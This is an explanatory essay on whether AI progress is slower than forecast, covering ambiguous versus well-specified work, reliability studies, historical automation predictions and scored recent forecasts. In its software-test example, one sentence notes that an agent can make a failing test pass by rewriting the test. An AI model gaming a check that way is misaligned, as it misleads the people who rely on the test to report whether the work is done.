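# Is AI progress slower than people expect? Evidence on pace and on the gap between well-specified and ambiguous work

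## What is claimed, and what would show it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2020s, but some people argue that progress is slower than the public expects, because AI does narrow, clearly described tasks well and does badly at ambiguous work that calls for judgement. If they are right, AI will take over far fewer jobs in the near term than its exam results suggest.

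Most of the AI systems discussed here run on language models. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and work through problems. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

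Much of the recent improvement comes from training on verifiable rewards. Developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the computer scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which developers were using by October 2025 to improve the reasoning of all the major general-purpose models, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Because the method depends on an automatic check, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. Most benchmarks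 also need an automatic check, and one that can score a benchmark can usually serve as a training signal. The tasks where AI is easiest to measure therefore tend to be those where it is easiest to improve, so someone who looks only at benchmarks sees mainly the work AI does best.

The best models of late 2026 are strong by any earlier standard. By July they often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, according to the podcast host Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do whatever a person can). In September OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this result with what researchers had forecast. In November METR, a nonprofit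 that tests AI systems, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR also spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. METR's best guess, as reported by Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. But models from the same year lost money when they were put in charge of a café and a shop.

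Wiblin states the sceptical view well, though he does not hold it. On this view, models are excellent at code and mathematics because those fields supply fast, dense feedback, which most jobs don't. A chief executive has to decide what to pay attention to, deal with odd problems as they arrive, and choose among options that nobody has listed. The effects of a choice appear after weeks, months or years, and even then it may be impossible to tell whether it was right. So AI is harder to train for such work, is worse at it now, and is probably improving at it more slowly. The rate of improvement matters most, because the gap between well-specified and ambiguous work only means a delay if AI improves equally fast at both, but grows if AI improves more slowly at ambiguous work.

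Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, that the gap is growing. He uses records from inside OpenAI and Google, where agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person minutes, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives hours. Li (2026) takes a more extreme position in *Metis AI*, arguing that some work done entirely on computers will resist automation however good the models get, because the obstacle lies in human institutions and relationships.

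These arguments conflate two questions, whether AI has progressed more slowly than people forecast and how far performance on well-specified tasks carries over to ambiguous ones. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* compares this to travel, where arrival time depends on both speed and distance. AI could beat every forecast about mathematics and still be decades from running a company. If skill carries over well, AI could also fall behind forecasts but start doing ambiguous work soon after it masters well-specified work.

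### Expected by whom, and by when

The claim that AI progress is slower than expected can be tested only if it specifies a forecaster, a quantity and a date. Todd compared about 18 months of progress with several groups' predictions. As of autumn 2026, superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments (usually on geopolitical questions), had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

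The choice of quantity matters as much. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic together would have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Assessments of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes an unusually fast takeoff, differ widely. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and that the largest AI company earned well above what it projected for September 2026. Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that agents finish at an 80% success rate by a factor of more than 100. Both can be correct, since Todd's comparison is mostly about the pace of events and Naam's is about how much work an agent can do alone.

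Expectations can also change within months, so a claim that 2026 fell short of them needs to include the month in which people held them. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### Where ambiguity comes from

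Narrow automation means giving a machine a task whose limits a person has already set, while people keep the rest of the job. It works best on well-specified tasks, where the goal, the materials and the test of success are given at the start. In an ambiguous task, whoever does the work must figure out some of the goal, the relevant facts or the test of success. That takes judgement, which means choosing well when no quick or agreed check shows which option is right. A machine can be very good at well-specified tasks without replacing anyone. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* points out that an AI that passes the bar exam has not displaced lawyers.

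Ambiguity has at least four sources, and they call for different abilities. One is that the goal may be unclear. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in real workplaces sometimes don't know which task needs doing. Even a short request can omit its main requirement. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* reports that a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several chatbots he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. He had not mentioned that the car had to get there too, because a person would not need to be told.

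A task description may leave out context. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines context as information that experienced employees use, but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. In its example, the maintainer of a software package has a bug to fix. Unlike an equally skilled outsider, she can guess the cause from earlier bugs in the package, knows the code well enough to find the fault, and knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

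There may also be no agreed test of success. Sorting legal requests by area of law has right answers, but preparing a legal filing doesn't, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where people lack information, and equivocality, where they have the same information but read it differently. More data resolves only uncertainty. Li concludes that AI cannot help where interpretations conflict, but a model might well set out the rival readings or propose a compromise, even if the parties have to accept it themselves. Part of Li's case is about accountability rather than ability. He grants that a task can be trivial for a computer and still require a named person to answer for the result,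 a requirement that would remain however capable AI became.

The situation may also change during the work, as goals shift and other people react, including opponents. Li's example is a small hobby forum where spammers adapt to each new spam filter within weeks.

Two requests to a software team show the difference. One is "fix this failing test". A software test is a short program that runs another piece of code and checks the output. An agent that receives this request has the code, the test and the error message. It can change a line, run the test, read the new error and try again, fifty times if need be, and a pass ends the matter. (Not quite: an agent can also make a test pass by rewriting the test. Even a clear task has a goal behind the check.)

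The other request is "make customers stop complaining about checkout". The quickest way to satisfy it literally is to remove the complaint form. Presumably the manager wants less annoyed customers, or perhaps more completed sales, and these goals can conflict. The reasons for the present design may not be written down. For example, the finance team may have insisted on an extra security step after a fraud two years ago. It may also be hard to tell whether a new page has worked. Complaints might fall in January only because fewer people shop then, and the sales and finance teams may judge the same page differently. The payment provider might also change its rules halfway through the work.

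Somebody on the team will eventually discover that the address form rejects some foreign postcodes. The job is then nearly as clear as fixing the failing test, and an agent can probably do it. Much of the human work in the checkout request is tracing the complaint to the postcode problem. Narrow automation begins after that work is done, and people disagree about whether AI can also do the earlier part.

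### Capability, reliability and use

People often cite evidence about one of these as evidence about another. Capability is what a system can do, and benchmarks usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used one benchmark of general assistant tasks and another that simulates a customer service desk. The researchers ran each model on each task five times. They also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, altered data formats, and made tools fail on purpose.

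Their measure of consistent outcomes takes p, the share of tries at a task that succeed, and averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Five successes in five tries give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Four successes in five give 0.36, and succeeding half the time gives 0. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Recent models did estimate their own chance of being right more accurately, and they broke the customer service desk's rules less often. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base of evidence. Whatever the trend, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work,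 but unacceptable where nobody does.

An overall success rate can also hide how much a model's reliability varies from task to task. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that a model that succeeds half the time across a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third, so a company that wanted to do without staff would still need someone for the tasks the model never completes.

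How much people actually use AI is a separate question. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but an estimate cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay put this use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such lags. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a conference keynote, Narayanan distinguishes the capabilities of models from the products that make them usable, the early adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. He argues that the reorganisation takes decades. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric generators, and it took about 40 years to work out factory layouts that exploited electric power. Narayanan compares AI with the industrial revolution, so he does not expect slow change because he thinks AI is weak.

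*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, takes the opposite view, that adoption is slow because models lack ability. Companies routinely hire people despite the risk of choosing badly, and copies of an AI worker they had already vetted would be much easier to take on. Patel argues that if models could do what knowledge workers do, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, and he estimated that actual revenue was four orders of magnitude below that. The inference is reasonable, but the gap has narrowed quickly. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars, a few hundred times the $100 billion in revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026. By the same reasoning, this rise in revenue is a sign that models have become more capable.

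### What would settle it

The question of pace is fairly easy to settle when forecasts give dates and numbers. It is much harder to tell how far skill at well-specified tasks carries over to ambiguous ones. Wiblin calls this one of the most important open questions about AI's future and says no existing test can answer it, because there is no common unit for measuring progress on the two kinds of task. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at one and 10% better at the other.

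An indirect approach is to ask whether training on tasks a computer can check also improves work it can't check. If the improvement is large, more of the same training might be enough to reach human level at both. If it is small, the result would be AI that is superhuman at programming but still mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin could find no published measurement of the effect, though he suspects the companies know more than they release.

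The direct approach is to give AI the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor say the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build the application and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. Wiblin would change his mind considerably if the AI-run shops began making a profit against human competitors. The shops' losses so far are weaker evidence than a profit would be, because most new cafés with human owners also close within a few years. To conclude much from the losses, we would need to know how a human manager would have done with the same premises and rent.

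## Past predictions of automation and what happened

In the first years of AI research, people were already distinguishing clear problems from unclear ones and predicting that computers would soon handle both. In a 1957 talk, the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell called a problem well-structured if someone could state it in numbers and solve it by a known procedure. They said that most of an executive's important decisions were ill-structured. Their examples were drafting a sick-leave policy, which requires finding words rather than numbers, and judging the quality of a school system, which nobody can calculate. They believed that computers had just begun to solve ill-structured problems too.

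Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints four forecasts that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made in 1957 for the next ten years. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about computer programs.

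The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true. In 1996, 29 years after the deadline, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, but not everyone would call that result important. The music prediction is too vague to score, because it doesn't specify which critics had to like the music or how much.

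Many early researchers thought chess contained the general principles of intelligence, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. They expected a program that mastered chess to be most of the way to mastering everything else. Deep Blue could only play chess, so in this case skill at a well-specified task hardly carried over to other tasks.

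### Simon, Minsky and their colleagues

Simon's best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, so American Heritage (2001) gives the deadline as 1985. Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Machines were still far from this ability on both dates. But Simon expected people to keep the work where their advantage over machines was greatest, such as handling rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and face-to-face service.

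Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s. *American Heritage* reports that by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a bolder prediction to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", so the prediction probably shouldn't count against Minsky.

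These forecasts were not the consensus at the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 42% expected it to take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult for computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct. Most early publications gave no timetable, so the dates people still quote come mainly from the optimists.

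### Machine translation before 1966

At a demonstration in January 1954, an IBM computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), quotes Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, as predicting that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation might be "an accomplished fact" in important subject areas of several languages. He added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other.

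The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian words. One rule reversed the order of certain word pairs, so the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". Dostert estimated that scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred such rules.

Twelve years later, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, reviewed the results. Its report, ALPAC (1966), found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. In a test on physics documents, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than those reading a human translation. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team had resorted to correcting the output by hand, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

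ALPAC printed the 1954 machine-translated sentences near passages from four newer systems, and the 1954 sentences were easier to read. The 1954 team had selected simple sentences, whereas the newer systems translated a real article on space biology. The committee called early results on selected text "deceptively encouraging".

According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for research on the subject for about twenty years and left the public and other scientists with the message that machine translation was hopeless. That message was wrong. The report had quoted a researcher who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical, and by the late 1990s people could get rough translations of web pages for free.

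### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Both deadlines have passed. US radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400.

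Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. The advice was bad, since a hospital that followed it would now be short of staff, but the prediction has held up better. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that AI matches or exceeds physicians' performance. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist, is more reserved in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*. He rates AI as equal to an ordinary radiologist or emergency doctor on emergency images of the chest, bones and muscles, but below a radiologist who specialises in them. He also says it creates work, for instance by flagging a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour.

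Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Reading an image is the best-specified part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also combine the image with the patient's history and decide which findings are urgent. Demand also grew because better imaging led doctors to order more scans. Radiologists have some legal protection as well. One of the radiologists Xataka interviewed notes that European law requires human supervision of diagnostic AI, which would keep a person involved even if the software never made a mistake.

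### Self-driving cars and a bet with fixed terms

Ford and Tesla both made ambitious promises about self-driving cars in 2016. In August, Ford said that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels working in a ride-hailing service. It closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. DSHR's Blog (February 2026) described Tesla's robotaxi service as still relying on drivers in the cars, with remote operators as a second layer of supervision.

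Google did better, but it took 11 years. It started its self-driving project in 2009, turned it into a company, Waymo, in 2016, and opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, attributes such delays to the fact that each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. A car that handles 99% of junctions correctly will look excellent in a short video, but it will get through a hundred junctions without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a car that handles 99.9% correctly.

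Most of these promises left room to argue about what counted. The journalist Timothy B. Lee and the economics writer Ryan Avent made a bet with more precise terms. Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) wagered $500 that on her 16th birthday, in 2026, a person without a driving licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep, and wake up there three or four hours later. The trip had to be legal and the car commercially available to buy or hire. Research prototypes and limited regulatory trials didn't count, and nobody could help guide the car, either from inside or remotely.

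Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, because no company was selling that trip. If Waymo had offered it, the men might still have argued about remote help, because the bet didn't define "helping to guide". Waymo's cars drive themselves, but staff can advise them in ambiguous situations such as construction zones. The requirement that the trip be legal could also have decided the bet by itself. CoMotion's *A Speed Bump for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026) reports that in February New York's governor withdrew a bill to legalise robotaxis in New York City because it lacked support in the legislature.

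Lee's reasons for expecting to win the bet hold up well. He argued that prototypes take longer to become products than people expect, that a manufacturer would face large lawsuits after any crash, and that regulators would be cautious. He also thought the delays would add up, because the legal work would start in earnest only after the technical work was nearly done. But he had doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s. By 2026, people without licences had been taking driverless taxis in some American cities for years, so Avent might have won a bet that named different cities.

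### Predictions that machines would fail

Sceptics made mistakes too. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving as an example of work that would be very hard to automate. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much at once that it was hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules. Three years later, driverless cars drove around a mock town among other vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a US government competition. By 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads, with a person ready to take the wheel.

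Levy and Murnane were right that the rules for driving were too hard to write, but they didn't foresee how much of the problem engineers could solve by training software on examples. Their prediction about what machines could do failed within a few years. Their prediction held up much longer for employment, as truck drivers still had jobs twenty years later.

Experts also underestimated AI at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in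 March 2016.

Self-driving cars took more than a decade to go from prototype to public service, while Go programs took five months to go from first beating a professional to beating a top player. Go has exact rules and a result that can be determined automatically, so AlphaGo could practise against itself millions of times, and nobody had to adapt it to a messier setting afterwards. AI also learned simple programming quickly. Researchers had expected it to write standard algorithms in Python by 2026, but a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates the achievement to 2021.

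### The 47% figure

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation. The paper estimated only which jobs could technically be automated, "perhaps" over a decade or two, and did not predict how many of them employers would automate. Many readers nevertheless took the figure to mean that half of all jobs would disappear.

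Frey and Osborne estimated how likely each of 702 occupations in a US government database was to be automatable. With a group of machine learning researchers, they first labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not, choosing cases they felt sure about. The test was whether people could specify an occupation's tasks well enough, given plenty of data, for the best computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They then fitted a statistical model to these labels, using nine database ratings of what they saw as the main obstacles to automation: dexterity and awkward workspaces, originality and artistic skill, and social abilities such as negotiation and care. Occupations with an estimated probability above 70%, which they classed as high risk, employed 47% of workers.

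The 47% is therefore an extrapolation from 70 expert judgements made in the early 2010s. The model gave accountants a 94% probability of automation and fashion models 98%. It gave writers and developers of application software about 4%, because those jobs score highly on originality. Language models have since made some of their fastest progress in writing and programming, so the paper seems to have underestimated automation in these occupations, although its headline number is famous for overstating it overall.

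Later researchers mostly objected to treating an occupation as a single unit. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) used a survey that asked individual workers about their tasks. People with the same job title did quite different things, and many in supposedly automatable occupations spent time dealing with other people. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) used similar data from 32 countries and estimated 14%, with another 32% of jobs likely to change substantially. The gap between the 2013 paper's 47% and the later 9% comes largely from whether researchers assessed whole occupations or individual workers' tasks. None of these figures is a count of jobs lost. American employment grew in the decade after 2013, which counts against the popular reading of the 2013 paper as a forecast of job losses, but is weak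 evidence about how many jobs could technically be automated.

### A collection of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to get beyond famous examples by using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance. The year was sometimes hard to choose, since "within thirty years" can mean a range or an end date.

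The predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They also tested a rumour that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The rumour seems to be false, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

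Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a mistake in the comparison of experts with non-experts, which Armstrong and Sotala accepted. They had misread a spreadsheet column, taking a record of how each person reached a prediction for a record of whether that person was an expert. As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong divided the forecasters by occupation, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, and these percentages measure optimism rather than accuracy.

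The sample is also skewed. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from the same collection and found that 18 came from one close-knit group of futurists and 23 from interviews by a single person. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) adds that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that forecasts of early dates are more likely to be published. Both tendencies would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

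Armstrong and Sotala's general reason for distrusting such forecasts still holds despite the error. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, but someone predicting human-level AI gets none for decades. It is also hard to predict the timing of progress that depends on a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. No one in 2012 could sensibly have predicted the year it would be solved.

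### "They were wrong before"

AI researchers promised too much in 1957, 1967 and 2016, but this is weak evidence that they are promising too much now about human-level AI. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed will have failed. Someone looking back from 1990 would have seen only failures whether it was due in 1995 or 2095, so they could not have inferred the date from those failures alone.

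Past failures are a reason to trust forecasters less, but they don't show that AI is far away. If researchers had said "twenty years" in every decade regardless of the state of the field, their saying it today would not be evidence either way, and we should believe whatever we would have believed without it. Their forecast would suggest that AI is far away only if researchers were more optimistic when AI was more distant, and nothing in this record shows that they are.

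The record of past predictions is also unreliable. Simon and Hinton are often quoted because they were eminent and badly wrong, while few people remember the hundred-year estimate for Go. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls watching several people stake their careers on AI about a decade ago. He thought they were making a mistake, but the choice turned out far better than he had imagined. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, rarely stated a level of confidence, and usually offered no simple baseline for comparison. Careful wording makes forecasts much easier to score. Of 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, 69 had clear answers by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus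 AI Progress Tournament*.

The old cases are useful mainly as a guide to how forecasts go wrong. Dostert and Hinton each saw a machine do one part of a job well and predicted when machines would do the whole job. The car companies did much the same with their prototypes. To check whether someone is repeating this mistake, we can ask who chose the inputs for a demonstration, whether a person was standing by to correct the machine, and how often it failed. Levy and Murnane made a different mistake when they assumed that engineers would keep using the methods they had in 2004. A sceptic who points to the weaknesses of today's models needs a reason to think that models trained with the next method will share them.

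## Recent forecasts scored against results

Since 2022, several groups have published dated, numerical predictions about AI, and many can now be scored. Most underestimated the pace of progress. The largest miss was in mathematics, where AI did in 2026 what the typical AI researcher had expected in the 2050s. Forecasters also badly underestimated AI revenue. But on a well-known test of software repair, progress fell short of what two groups had predicted.

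### The forecasters and their scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP defines "expert" broadly, and the 277 experts behind its *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute published LEAP's forecasts from late 2025 in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and those from spring 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

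The AI Digest, an online publication, asked people around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Impacts surveyed a more conventional group in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that this survey covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences.

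Some forecasters graded their own predictions. The AI Futures Project did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, did so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Todd scored the forecasts he had made as a LEAP panellist alongside everyone else's.

Several of the forecasts concern time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. Group by group, the forecasts and results were:

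| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Year in which AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| Experts, 2022 | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
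| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
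| LEAP public, spring 2026 | The same | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (real faults in Python software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (security competition tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
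| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest respondents | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| AI 2027 authors, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| AI 2027 authors, April 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
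| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Cotra |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Todd |
| Most forecasters | Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |

### Why two reviews reached different verdicts

Todd found that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, while Epoch AI found that the AI Digest's respondents were roughly right on most benchmarks and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference comes from who made the forecasts, since the AI Digest's respondents probably expected faster progress than almost any other group. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, and Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel.

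The reviews also cover different periods. Epoch AI's review stopped at the end of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was about 40%. Nine months later it was 94%. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. His forecasts often fell between the two trends, and then the faster one continued.

He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two-point rise from 10% will forecast 12% instead of 20%. Near the top of a benchmark, such a forecast can be too high, because the few remaining problems may be the hardest or have faulty answers.

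That may be what happened with SWE-bench Verified. The best score was already about 72% after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and many respondents expected scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, as they usually do. Epoch AI calls the shortfall slightly puzzling, since faulty questions probably account for only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and in its own runs at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. A seven-point shortfall on one benchmark is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially as the same respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points.

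A single model release can also move forecasts a lot. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the o3 announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The benchmarks therefore did little to show which group was right, and the two groups may disagree less about test scores than about what the scores mean for real work.

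Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. Across all the resolved questions, the typical individual forecaster was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

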